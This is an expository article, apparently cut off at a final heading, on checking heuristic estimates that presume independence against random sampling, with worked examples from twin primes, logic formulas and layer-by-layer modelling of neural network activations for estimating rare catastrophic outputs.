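# Detecting unmodelled correlations by checking heuristic estimates against sampling

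## The presumption of independence and how it fails

A heuristic estimate is a best guess about a quantity, deduced from the structure of a computation and open to revision when someone notices structure that the guess left out. The computation can be a handful of logic gates or a large neural network, and the quantity is usually an average, such as how often the output is 1. Most of these estimates treat two quantities as independent unless someone has noticed a connection between them. If there is an unnoticed connection, the estimate can be badly wrong. The obvious way to check is to run the computation on random inputs.

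The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation working on the safety of advanced AI, wants such estimates for events that may be too rare to appear in testing. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a detector that flags an AI system's action as catastrophic when the action scores too high in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose that each high score depends on a feature inside the network that is active on one input in a hundred. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10^-40, which is far too small to measure by testing. But multiplying assumes that the 20 features are independent, and if they always activate together, the correct probability is 1/100.

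### Averages, covariances and samples

The mean of a quantity X, written E[X], is its average over the random inputs. For a quantity that is always 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of a 1. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Two quantities are independent when the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], and it is zero whenever X and Y are independent.

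Cumulants extend this to more than two variables. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define them by writing the average of a product as a sum over every way of dividing the variables into groups, where each division contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For one variable the cumulant is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three it works out as

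κ(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X,Y)E[Z] − Cov(X,Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y,Z)E[X],

which is whatever remains of the three-way average after subtracting everything that the means and the pairs account for. Toss two fair coins, score each +1 or −1, and let Z be the product of the two scores. Every pair among the three has covariance zero, yet XYZ is always 1, so the third cumulant is 1. A joint cumulant is zero when the variables split into groups that are independent of one another. For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in any number of dimensions) all cumulants from the third order up are zero.

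Plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, means drawing N inputs at random, running the computation on each and averaging the results. The typical error of that average, its standard error, is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single output. This formula is the same however complicated the computation is. An output of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so with 10,000 samples the standard error is at most 0.005. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

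### The default guess

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, gave the simplification its name. The presumption of independence is to estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] when nothing is known about how X and Y are related. For events, it means multiplying the two probabilities. The estimate sets the unknown covariance to zero, so if the two means are right, the error is exactly the covariance. The modest argument for doing this is that one has to guess something and has no reason to lean towards a positive or a negative relation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in essentially this form in 2012.

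Christiano and colleagues' main example is twin primes, pairs x and x+2 that are both prime. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Calculating the probability that x and x+2 are both prime is extraordinarily hard, so they presume that the two events are independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. This total grows without limit as N increases. Presuming independence across different pairs as well then gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes. Known corrections, such as the fact that if x is an odd prime then x+2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime, together raise the count by about 30 per cent but don't change the conclusion.

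The only two consecutive numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But the same calculation, applied to x and x+1, gives about 5,200 such pairs below a million and, again with probability 1, infinitely many in all.

### Chance and the overlooked relation

Christiano and colleagues separate two reasons why an estimate of this kind is uncertain. One is chance. The calculation gives about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would not be surprising. The other is defeasibility, their term for the possibility that the estimate would change completely if someone noticed a relation between the events, such as the fact that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The calculated probabilities cover only chance, so "probability 1" for neighbouring primes looks just as firm as "probability 1" for twin primes.

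The heuristic estimate for a³ + b³ = c³ fails in the same way, but less obviously. The calculation in the same paper predicts infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, though very sparse ones, with about one for a and b up to 100 and about three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. If the estimate were right, an empty search would have a probability of about 5 per cent, so it could be just bad luck. The actual cause is that the solutions are related. A fixed formula generates every large solution from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. The search could only suggest that something was wrong, and it took algebra to find the cause.

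Most revisions are much smaller. For fourth powers, the first estimate of the chance of any solution is 2.8 per cent, and successive considerations change it to 2.3, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2 per cent. Sometimes the naive calculation is right. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the presumption of independence gives infinitely many, thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. From a random sample of Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues judged that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They were grading their own arguments and warn against taking the figure too seriously, but it gives some idea of how widely this one assumption applies.

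Overlooking a relation can also make the estimate for rare cases wrong while the estimate for typical cases stays accurate. In the paper's example, 15 billiard balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless table and roll off in random directions. Treating the balls as independent implies that the chance of finding most of them on the left settles at almost exactly one half within 20 seconds, and that the remaining bias to the left shrinks exponentially with time. This ignores the possibility that all 15 balls start out well apart and moving almost parallel to the dividing line, so that they never collide and stay on the left. The probability of such a start shrinks only as about 1/t^15, where t is the time for which the balls have to stay on the left, so for large t it accounts for most of the remaining bias. The estimate of one half is still accurate, but an estimate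 of the small excess over one half would be wrong by a factor that grows without limit as t increases.

### Deduction and experiment

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They model it on a proof checker, but a proof checker gives no verdict until it has a complete proof, whereas an estimator always returns a number, even when it has no arguments. The estimator takes a set of arguments rather than a single one because a later argument may overturn an earlier one.

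The simplest estimator for a logic circuit applies the presumption of independence at every gate. The authors try it on a circuit with three input bits, in which two AND gates feed a final XOR gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The estimator gives each AND gate a 3/8 probability of outputting 1, so its estimate for the whole circuit is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. But the two AND gates share an input and are highly correlated, and the circuit outputs 1 on only 2 of the 8 possible inputs, so the true probability is 0.25. In this setting, an argument could be a note that the two gates tend to agree, and a good estimator would lower its estimate when given that note.

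The paper lists six desirable properties for an estimator, such as that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates and that irrelevant arguments change nothing, but reports no known estimator that has all six. It does not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because that is too much to hope for. Suppose three unknowns A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and their sum is estimated at 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct argument has made the estimate worse.

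Plain sampling would count as a heuristic estimator under the bare definition, so Christiano and colleagues focus on estimators that deduce the answer from the structure of the computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls such estimates mechanistic. It says the term has no formal definition but gives an example. Suppose a crude argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the network is then run on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and outputs 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as about 1, because it treats the 100 inputs as representative. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because it includes the 100 known values but has no structural reason to connect them with the rest, so it keeps the estimate of 0 for all other inputs.

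Deduction is a poor way to get the right answer here, but it gives a reason for the answer and sometimes saves a lot of work. Telling a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512 by sampling would take about 2^256 samples, while for many circuits a short heuristic argument can do it. Wu and colleagues also report that deduced estimates can rival sampling for wide networks with random weights. But sampling is better at guarding against missed correlations, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. If 1,000 random inputs all give an output of 1, they find that more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because a heuristic argument can miss a key consideration and a sample average can't. A dependence between two gates affects the sampled outputs whether or not anyone has noticed it, so samples can expose a relation that the estimator's own probabilities omit.

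### Twenty clauses that share a variable

A small problem from logic shows the failure in numbers that can be checked by hand. A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses joined by AND, where each clause joins three variables, or their negations, by OR. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats each clause as a function of the assignment and multiplies the clauses together. If a true clause counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the average of this product over all assignments is the fraction that satisfy the formula. Estimating that average is the E[XY] problem with more factors.

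Let every variable be a fair coin flip. A clause with three different variables is false on only one of their eight settings, so it is true with probability 7/8, and for C clauses the presumption of independence gives (7/8)^C. That is exact when no variable appears in more than one clause. When variables repeat, the error can go either way. The Alignment Research Center's tail-risk paper gives this formula with three clauses and five variables:

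(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5).

Of the formula's 32 assignments, 20 satisfy it, a fraction of 0.625, while assuming independence gives 0.670. Any two of its clauses share a variable that appears with opposite signs, so no assignment makes both false. Together, the clauses therefore rule out more assignments than they would if they failed independently.

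Another example in the same paper is a variable that appears in 20 clauses, never negated. A simplified version is a formula with 20 clauses of the form (x1 or a_i or b_i), for i from 1 to 20. All 41 variables are fair coin flips, and each one except x1 appears in exactly one clause.

Assuming independence gives an estimate of (7/8)^20, or about 0.069. The exact probability depends on x1. Half the time x1 is true, which makes all twenty clauses true. Otherwise x1 is false and each clause reduces to (a_i or b_i), which is true with probability 3/4. These reduced clauses share no variables, so they are independent, and all twenty are true with probability (3/4)^20, or about 0.003. The formula is therefore true with probability 1/2 + (1/2)(3/4)^20, or about 0.502, roughly seven times the estimate.

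The estimate uses the correct failure rate for clauses. Each is false for one assignment in eight, so an average of 2.5 of the twenty are false, with or without independence. The error is in how the failures are distributed across assignments. If they were independent, nearly every assignment would make at least one clause false, which is enough to make the formula false. In fact, clauses fail only in the half of the assignments where x1 is false, where an average of five are false per assignment.

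The dependence between any two clauses is also small. Both are true with probability 25/32, about 0.781, where independence gives 0.766, so their covariance is only 1/64. Someone who examined a single pair could reasonably ignore it. The sevenfold error appears only because all twenty clauses share the same variable.

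## Testing an estimate against random samples

Someone who estimated the twenty-clause formula at 0.069, without noticing that every clause contains x1, could find the mistake by trying 20 random assignments. If the estimate were right, one or two would satisfy the formula, but about ten do. The error is clear here without a statistical test. Most gaps are narrower, and the tester then has to decide how large a difference between the estimate and the sample average is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

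### The procedure

Let h be the heuristic estimate of a computation's mean output. Before running anything, the tester writes down which output h refers to, the value of h, the number of samples N and the size of gap that will count as a failure. The tester then draws N new random inputs, runs the computation on each and averages the outputs to get m. The discrepancy is h − m. If h is exactly right, the discrepancy comes only from the luck of the draw and its typical size is the standard error, σ/√N. So the tester divides by that:

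z = (h − m) / (σ/√N).

Unless N is small or the output is nearly always the same, z roughly follows a bell curve, and a tester who rejects an estimate whenever z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 will wrongly reject about 5 per cent of correct estimates. If the output can only be 0 or 1 and h is correct, the standard deviation is σ = √(h(1−h)). For other outputs, the tester has to use the sample's standard deviation.

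The tester has to pick the output before looking at the samples. Otherwise they will tend to pick one with a large gap, and among many outputs a few have large gaps by luck. The inputs have to be new because adjusting an estimate to fit a set of samples also fits some of their chance error, which makes the gap on those samples too small. Wu and Hilton (2024) took a similar precaution when comparing estimation methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They developed the methods on four input distributions and tested the finished versions on four others.

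### How many samples a gap needs

Suppose the true mean differs from h by δ. Then z centres on δ√N/σ instead of 0. A bell-curve variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its centre 20 per cent of the time, so for z to pass 1.96 in 80 per cent of runs, its centre has to be at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. Solving for N gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 σ²/δ².

Statisticians call the 80 per cent the power of the test. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples.

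*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a circuit with 100 input bits whose heuristic estimate is 0.5 and whose true mean is about 0.49. It says that about 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. With that many samples the standard error is 0.005, so the gap is two standard errors. If the limit is set at 1.96 standard errors, nearly half of all runs of this size would miss the gap. For 80 per cent power, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25/0.0001, or about 19,600 samples.

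For the twenty-clause formula, σ is about 0.25 if the estimate is right and 0.50 in reality. With two different values the formula becomes N = (1.96σ_h + 0.84σ_μ)²/δ², where σ_h is the standard deviation that the estimate implies and σ_μ is the true one. The result is five samples. The bell curve is unreliable for so few, but counting exactly gives nearly the same answer. If the tester declares a failure when two or more of the five assignments satisfy the formula, a correct estimate would fail 4 per cent of the time and this wrong one fails 81 per cent of the time. Twenty samples leave a comfortable margin. With the threshold at five satisfying assignments, false alarms drop to 1 per cent and the test catches the error more than 99 per cent of the time. A typical run has ten, and if 0.069 were correct, ten or more would turn up about once in four million runs. (The bell curve would put this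 at about 10^-14, which is a good reason to count exactly when N is small.)

The same calculation works for the other small circuits and formulas. In another example from the Alignment Research Center, (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3), assuming independence counts x2 twice and gives 1/16, while the true mean is 1/8.

| Computation | Estimate | True mean | Samples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty clauses sharing x1 | 0.069 | 0.502 | 5 |
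| Two AND gates feeding an XOR gate | 0.469 | 0.250 | 38 |
| (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) | 0.0625 | 0.125 | about 145 |
| Three clauses on five variables | 0.670 | 0.625 | about 875 |
| 100-bit circuit | 0.5 | 0.49 | about 19,600 |

The three circuits in the middle have at most 32 possible inputs, so trying every input would give the exact answer. But the number of samples the test needs depends only on the gap and σ, so a circuit with a billion gates and the same gap and σ would need the same number.

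A test with more samples can detect smaller gaps, so a result without an alarm has to be interpreted in light of the sample size. For an estimate near 0.5, a test of 10,000 samples that raises no alarm is decent evidence against gaps larger than about 0.014 (2.8 standard errors), but weak evidence against smaller ones.

### When the gap is luck in the circuit

With a million samples, the standard error falls to 0.0005, so the gap of 0.01 in the 100-bit circuit is 20 standard errors. That is too large to attribute to the random choice of inputs, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the estimator has missed a correlation between gates.

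The Alignment Research Center describes two ways the gap could arise. Different gates might reuse the same inputs, which would correlate different parts of the circuit. Or only the first 10 input bits might affect the output, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49 per cent of the 1,024 possible patterns of those bits.

Suppose the outputs on the 1,024 patterns are effectively random, as if the circuit's builder had tossed a coin for each one. The true mean is then the average of 1,024 coin tosses, and its standard deviation is 0.5/√1024, or about 0.016. More than half of all circuits built this way would have a mean at least 0.01 away from 0.5. This circuit outputs 1 on about 502 patterns rather than the expected 512, and if the outputs are random, chance alone explains the difference. Without running the circuit on the patterns, 0.5 was the best available guess.

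If the output were instead independently random on each of the 2^100 inputs, the standard deviation of the true mean would be 0.5/2^50, about 4 × 10^-16, and chance could not produce a gap of 0.01. The gap that chance can explain therefore depends on how many effectively independent values go into the mean, and the average output alone isn't enough to determine that number.

The test therefore needs a term for the heuristic's own expected error. Let τ be the typical size of the error that remains when the estimate has taken account of all the relevant structure. With fresh inputs, this error is independent of the sampling error, so the two variances add:

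z = (h − m) / √(τ² + σ²/N).

In the 1,024-pattern case, τ is 0.016. Including τ lowers z from 2 to about 0.6 with 10,000 samples and from 20 to about 0.6 with a million, so the gap is unremarkable at any sample size.

Including τ also limits what the test can detect, because more samples shrink only the σ²/N part. To detect a systematic shift of δ with 80 per cent power, the tester needs

N = σ² / ((δ/2.8)² − τ²),

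and if δ is less than 2.8τ, no number of samples is enough. For the 1,024 patterns that limit is about 0.044. A shift of 0.05 takes about 3,400 samples, where the formula without τ would give 785.

Improving the estimate lowers the limit. When only 10 bits are known to matter, the Alignment Research Center suggests that the estimator run the circuit on as many patterns of those bits as time allows and treat the rest as 50/50. This lowers τ to about 0.011 if 512 of the 1,024 patterns are checked, and to zero if all are checked.

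### Where the expected error comes from

One can calculate τ from the presumption of independence, as in the coin-toss calculation. The same approach applies to the empty search for solutions to a³ + b³ = c³, where Christiano and colleagues expected about three. The search covered every case up to a million, so there was no sampling error and τ accounted for the whole spread. If solutions turned up independently, their number would vary by about √3, or 1.7, so finding none is only 1.7 standard deviations below the estimate. Yet the estimate did leave out a real relation, so a small z doesn't show that an estimate is sound. The method is also somewhat circular, since it relies on the assumption being tested. Someone who wrongly believed that all 100 bits of the circuit mattered would set τ at 4 × 10^-16 and raise a false alarm.

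The alternative is to measure τ on similar computations. Wu and colleagues did this for a different purpose, comparing their estimates for random networks with averages over 2^34 samples (about 17 billion). They express mean squared error as a multiple of the variance of a single output, so plain sampling with N samples has an error of exactly 1/N. An estimator with an error of 1/M is as accurate as M samples, and the denominator of the test becomes σ√(1/M + 1/N). Once N is well above M, more samples hardly make the test more sensitive.

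A measured τ is reliable only if the networks used to measure it resemble the network under test. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees for random weights but not for partly trained networks, and a τ from the former could be far too small for the latter. A τ can also be too large because the estimation algorithm is flawed. Wu and colleagues ran a version of their algorithm without its special handling of terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. The full version's error shrank as the networks got wider, but this version's error stayed flat. Someone who had only the flawed version and set τ from its past errors would treat its systematic error as normal and never get an alarm. If τ does not shrink when theory predicts that it should, that is a reason to look for missing structure.

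Selection is another problem. The Alignment Research Center considers a training process that tries many random parameter settings and keeps an unusually unlucky one. Out of 1,000 random circuits that each depend on 10 bits, the most extreme typically misses 0.5 by about 0.05, more than three times τ, even though its gates may not be related in any way the estimator missed. A tester who didn't know about the selection would look for a correlation. This matters for neural networks because training is also a selection process.

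If z is still large after all this, the estimate has probably left out some structure. This assumes that every gap too large for chance has an explanation, which the Center believes but has not proved.

### Many outputs

One run of a language model gives a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, so a tester can check every token's estimated probability against the same set of samples without extra runs. The small transformers that Wu and Hilton studied have 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary. Testing each token at the 5 per cent level would flag about 2,400 of them even if every estimate were correct.

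The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. The chance of even one false alarm among all 48,262 is then at most 5 per cent, and this holds even though the tests share their samples. The limit on z rises from 1.96 to about 4.9, and the number of samples needed for a given gap and power rises about fourfold. That is a modest price for so many tests, because the tails of the bell curve fall off very fast. (The approximation is poor that far out for rare tokens, so there the tester should use exact counts.)

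It may take less computation to test again, using fresh inputs and checking only the tokens that raised an alarm. Of 2,400 false alarms, about 120 would recur in a second round and six in a third, while a real gap that is large for the sample size will be flagged each time. Reusing the original samples would not help, because they would still contain the chance errors that caused the false alarms. Searching for correlated pairs of variables inside a network involves many more comparisons, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables.

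### Repeated looks

Computing z after each batch of samples and stopping as soon as it passes 1.96 raises the false-alarm rate, because a correct estimate gets many chances to fail. With ten evenly spaced checks, the rate is about 19 per cent instead of 5, and a tester who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Fixing N in advance avoids the problem but can waste samples, because the tester has to finish the run even if the answer is obvious early on.

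Anytime-valid tests let the tester check the result after every sample. For outputs of 0 or 1, a simple version works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a number q as a guess at the true mean if the estimate h is wrong. After each output, the tester multiplies the stake by q/h if the output is 1, or by (1−q)/(1−h) if it is 0. If h is correct, the average multiplier is h × q/h + (1−h) × (1−q)/(1−h) = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, however long the run. The tester can therefore declare a failure whenever the stake reaches 20 and keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5 per cent.

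For the twenty-clause formula with q = 0.5, a satisfying assignment multiplies the stake by about 7.2 and any other roughly halves it. If the first two assignments both satisfy the formula, the stake reaches 52 and the test ends. For the 100-bit circuit with q = 0.49, the multipliers are 0.98 and 1.02, and the stake takes about 15,000 samples on average to reach 20 if q equals the true mean. Splitting the stake between q = 0.49 and q = 0.51, to cover a gap in either direction, raises the average to about 18,400.

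In an unlimited run, a test of the exact value h will eventually reject nearly every heuristic estimate, because hardly any are exactly right. To avoid this, the test can instead bet against the nearer edge of the range h ± 2τ. In the 1,024-pattern case, that range is about 0.47 to 0.53. A true mean of 0.49 is inside it, so the false-alarm guarantee still applies however long the run continues.

### Errors that cancel

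An estimate can match the true mean even when it combines two wrong calculations, because their errors can cancel. Take a circuit with a selector bit s, which is 1 half the time. When s is 1, the output is A AND B, where A and B are each 1 half the time and always agree. When s is 0, the output is C AND D, where C and D are each 1 half the time and always disagree. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 1/4 for each branch and therefore 1/4 for the circuit. But A AND B is 1 half the time and C AND D is never 1, so the circuit's true mean is also 1/4. The discrepancy between the estimate and the sample mean is zero apart from sampling error, and even a billion samples of the output would not reveal that the estimator has both branches wrong.

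This can cause problems even though the final answer is right. If s is 1 on 90 per cent of inputs in some new setting, the true mean becomes 0.45 while the estimate stays at 0.25. Someone who notices only that A and B agree will raise the estimate to 3/8 and make it worse, because this valid correction removes one of two errors that had been cancelling out. To find such errors, the tester has to compare estimates and averages for parts of the computation or for subsets of the inputs. Testing separately the inputs where s is 1 would show an average of 1/2 against an estimate of 1/4.

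### Rare events

The test is weakest for the rare events that motivated heuristic estimates. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in a million and we draw 65,536 samples, the budget of model runs that Wu and Hilton gave each method. The chance of never seeing the event is (1 − 10^-6)^65,536, or about 94 per cent. If the true probability were 10^-12, we would be practically certain not to see it. Seeing no events therefore gives almost no reason to prefer an estimate of 10^-6 over one of 10^-12. At the 5 per cent level, it rules out only probabilities above about 4.6 × 10^-5, or roughly 3/N, where N is the number of samples.

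A single occurrence is much more informative. If the estimate is 10^-12, the chance of seeing the event at least once in 65,536 samples is about 7 in 100 million, so one sighting is enough to reject the estimate. But if the true probability is one in a million, only about 6 per cent of runs of that size include a sighting. A 95 per cent chance of seeing the event at least once requires about three million samples.

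How easily sampling exposes an underestimate depends on how rare the event really is, however small the estimate. For the catastrophe detector, estimated at 10^-40 when the truth was 1/100, about 300 samples would expose the error with 95 per cent probability. An estimate of 10^-12 for an event with probability 10^-6 is off by a much smaller factor, but the error would take many more samples to detect.

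The formula for z can also mislead. If all 65,536 outputs are 0, their standard deviation is 0, and a tester who used it would put every positive estimate infinitely many standard errors from the sample average. Using √(h(1−h)) instead avoids this, but it works only for outputs of 0 or 1. Suppose the output is a loss that is a million once in a million inputs and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, yet 94 per cent of runs would average exactly 0, making a correct estimate of 1 look badly wrong. Wu and colleagues worry about the same kind of loss in training, where a network that learns from samples may never be trained on the rare dangerous input.

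Squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide large relative errors in estimates of small probabilities. For a small true probability p, plain sampling with N samples has an expected squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero has a squared error of p². Guessing zero is therefore more accurate by this measure whenever p is below 1/N, as Wu and colleagues point out. If p is one in a million and N is 65,536, sampling has an expected squared error of about 1.5 × 10^-11. An estimate of 10^-12 is too small by a factor of a million, but its squared error is about 10^-12, roughly 15 times smaller than that of sampling.

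Wu and Hilton avoid this with a measure called Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the two and is zero when they are equal. An estimate of 10^-12 for an event with probability 10^-6 incurs a loss of about a million. The opposite mistake, an estimate of 10^-6 when the truth is 10^-12, incurs a loss of about 12.8. So the measure punishes underestimates far more than overestimates, which is the right way round if the event is a catastrophe. It is undefined for an estimate of exactly zero, the usual result of sampling a rare event, so they adjust each method's raw estimates with a fitted formula that can lift the zeros slightly.

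A better measure doesn't make the test work, because calculating the loss requires the true probability. Wu and Hilton estimated it from 2^32 samples, about 65,000 times the budget of the methods they compared. Someone who has only the 65,536 samples in that budget, none of which contains the event, would have to draw inputs in a way that makes the event more common.

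## Locating the error inside a network

A gap between estimate and sample at a network's output doesn't identify which part of the calculation caused it. Errors can also leave no gap, as in the circuit with the selector bit, which had two wrong branches. To locate an error, the tester has to compare estimates with samples at points inside the network, which requires an estimator that also makes predictions there.

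### Passing a distribution through the layers

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer and turns it into a new list. When the inputs are random, each layer's activations follow a probability distribution, but after a few layers this distribution is usually too complicated to write down.

Layer-by-layer activation modelling replaces the true distribution of each layer's activations with a simpler one. In the Alignment Research Center's description, the estimator uses a family of manageable distributions, such as all Gaussians, and describes the inputs by one member of the family. It works out how the first layer transforms that distribution, then replaces the result with the closest member of the family. It does the same for each later layer and reads the estimate off the last distribution. Wu (2025), in the thesis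 *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, calls working out the transformed distribution deduction and replacing it with a member of the family projection. Deduction is exact, so without the projections the final answer would be exact too, though usually impossible to compute.

If the family consists of finite lists of activations, no approximation is needed, and the estimate is exact for the inputs on the list. But this is the same as sampling, and it gives probability zero to any event that the list doesn't contain. A Gaussian also assigns probability to values that nobody has observed. For example, if X is standard normal (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1), X − 10 is positive about once in 10^23 draws, and a Gaussian model gives the correct probability without any draws.

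"Closest" is usually defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Under this definition, the closest Gaussian is the one with the same means and covariances. The divergence is an average, so typical inputs dominate it. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature that helps to predict catastrophes but is almost uninformative about ordinary inputs. A projection that minimises the divergence could drop this feature because keeping it would barely reduce the divergence. The Center lists finding a measure that is more sensitive to such features as an open problem.

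### Means and covariances

Christiano and colleagues describe mean propagation, the simplest estimator of this type for arithmetic circuits, which consist of additions and multiplications. It estimates the mean of each gate's output. At an addition, it adds the means of the two inputs, which is always correct. At a multiplication, it multiplies them, which is the presumption of independence. For a standard normal z, it therefore estimates the mean of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, although the true mean is 1.

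Covariance propagation also keeps the variance of every gate and the covariance of every pair. The mean of a product x_i x_j is then μ_i μ_j + σ_ij, where μ stands for a mean and σ_ij for the covariance, and this is exact if the stored numbers are. It gives 1 for z × z. But the algorithm also needs the covariance between the product and every other gate x_k, which depends on how three variables vary together. The stored covariances don't determine this, so the algorithm assumes that the three are jointly Gaussian and gets

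Cov(x_i x_j, x_k) = μ_j σ_ik + μ_i σ_jk.

Christiano and colleagues chose the Gaussian mainly because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with the given covariances, which roughly means that it adds the least further structure. They also see no general reason to expect a departure from the Gaussian to shift the estimate in one direction rather than the other. So the algorithm still relies on a presumption of independence. It tracks covariances between pairs of variables but presumes that there is no further relation among three or more.

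In informal trials on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable results than mean propagation. But it is easy to construct circuits on which it does worse than having no estimate. It is also slower, since the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of gates. A faster version tracks only a chosen list of pairs and treats the rest as independent, but it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

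In a typical neural network, each layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs. If the weights form a matrix W and the layer adds constants b, the means change from μ to Wμ + b and the covariance matrix changes from Σ to WΣWᵀ. Both rules are exact for any distribution. The layer then applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone. For a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after the ReLU is

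μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The covariance of two ReLU outputs has no such simple formula in general, and Wu recommends computing it numerically for each pair.

Let X be a standard normal variable, with A = ReLU(X) and B = ReLU(−X). A and B are never both positive, so AB is always 0. A and B each average about 0.399, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 0.159 for the average of AB. Covariance propagation starts with the covariance between X and −X, which is −1, and uses it to calculate a covariance of −0.159 between A and B. Adding this to 0.159 gives the correct average of 0.

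Shortcuts in this calculation can bring the error back. Wu and colleagues use a series for the covariance of two outputs, whose terms contain increasing powers of the covariance of the inputs. For A and B, the first term alone is −0.25. Stopping there would put the average of AB at about −0.09, which is impossible because AB is never negative. In a wide random network with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so the later terms quickly become negligible, but they don't when the covariance is −1.

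### Comparing and restarting

A second layer computes C = ReLU(A + B − 1). The table compares covariance propagation with an estimator that tracks means and variances but treats A and B as independent. Both estimators treat A + B as Gaussian.

| Quantity | Assuming independence | Covariance propagation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of A, and of B | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Covariance of A and B | 0 | −0.159 | −0.159 |
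| Variance of A + B | 0.682 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Mean of C | 0.238 | 0.153 | 0.167 |

Suppose a tester has only the independence estimate of 0.238 and finds that samples of C average about 0.167. The procedure below for tracing the gap is derived here from how these estimators work. It is not in the Alignment Research Center's description of layer-by-layer modelling, and the figures are calculated directly rather than taken from experiments.

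1. Run the estimator from the inputs to the output, and write down the mean and covariances that it predicts at every layer.
2. Run the network on N new random inputs, record the activations, and calculate the sampled means and covariances. The same N runs serve for every layer.
3. Compare the two sets of numbers at each layer.
4. For each layer, restart the prediction: take the sampled means and covariances of the layer before, and predict this one layer from them.

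The restarted prediction splits the gap at a layer into two parts:

predicted − sampled = (predicted − restarted) + (restarted − sampled).

The first bracket is the error that the layer inherited, and the second is the error made in passing through the layer itself.

In the example, the means at the first layer agree, but the estimator predicts a covariance of 0 where the samples give about −0.159. At the second layer, the restart uses the sampled covariance to calculate the variance of A + B and predicts 0.153 for C. The inherited error is therefore 0.238 − 0.153 = 0.085, and the second layer's own error is 0.153 − 0.167 = −0.014. The missing covariance between A and B causes an error larger than the total gap, and the second layer's own error offsets part of it.

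The missing correlation is also easier to detect close to its source. By the formula for 80 per cent power, with the true spread for σ, it takes roughly 20 samples to detect the covariance between A and B, about 190 to detect the resulting gap in C, and about 5,000 to detect the remaining error of 0.014. In a real network the tester would not know which pair to look at. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, so the comparison at each layer needs a correction for multiple tests.

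The restarted prediction also has sampling error, because it starts from sampled statistics. If the tester uses the same runs for both layers, the errors in the restarted prediction and the sampled value are correlated, and the ordinary standard error is wrong. The tester can instead divide the runs into batches, subtract the sampled value from the restarted prediction in each batch, and calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences.

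An error "made in this layer" can come from information the estimate dropped at an earlier layer. The restart assigns the error of −0.014 to the second layer, although the weighted sum and the ReLU there are ordinary. The error arises because the estimate treats A + B as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which would be negative about 9 per cent of the time. A + B is actually the absolute value of X, which is never negative. The first layer's means and covariances were correct, but they don't capture the full shape of the distribution, which affects the second layer's output.

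### A bit computed twice

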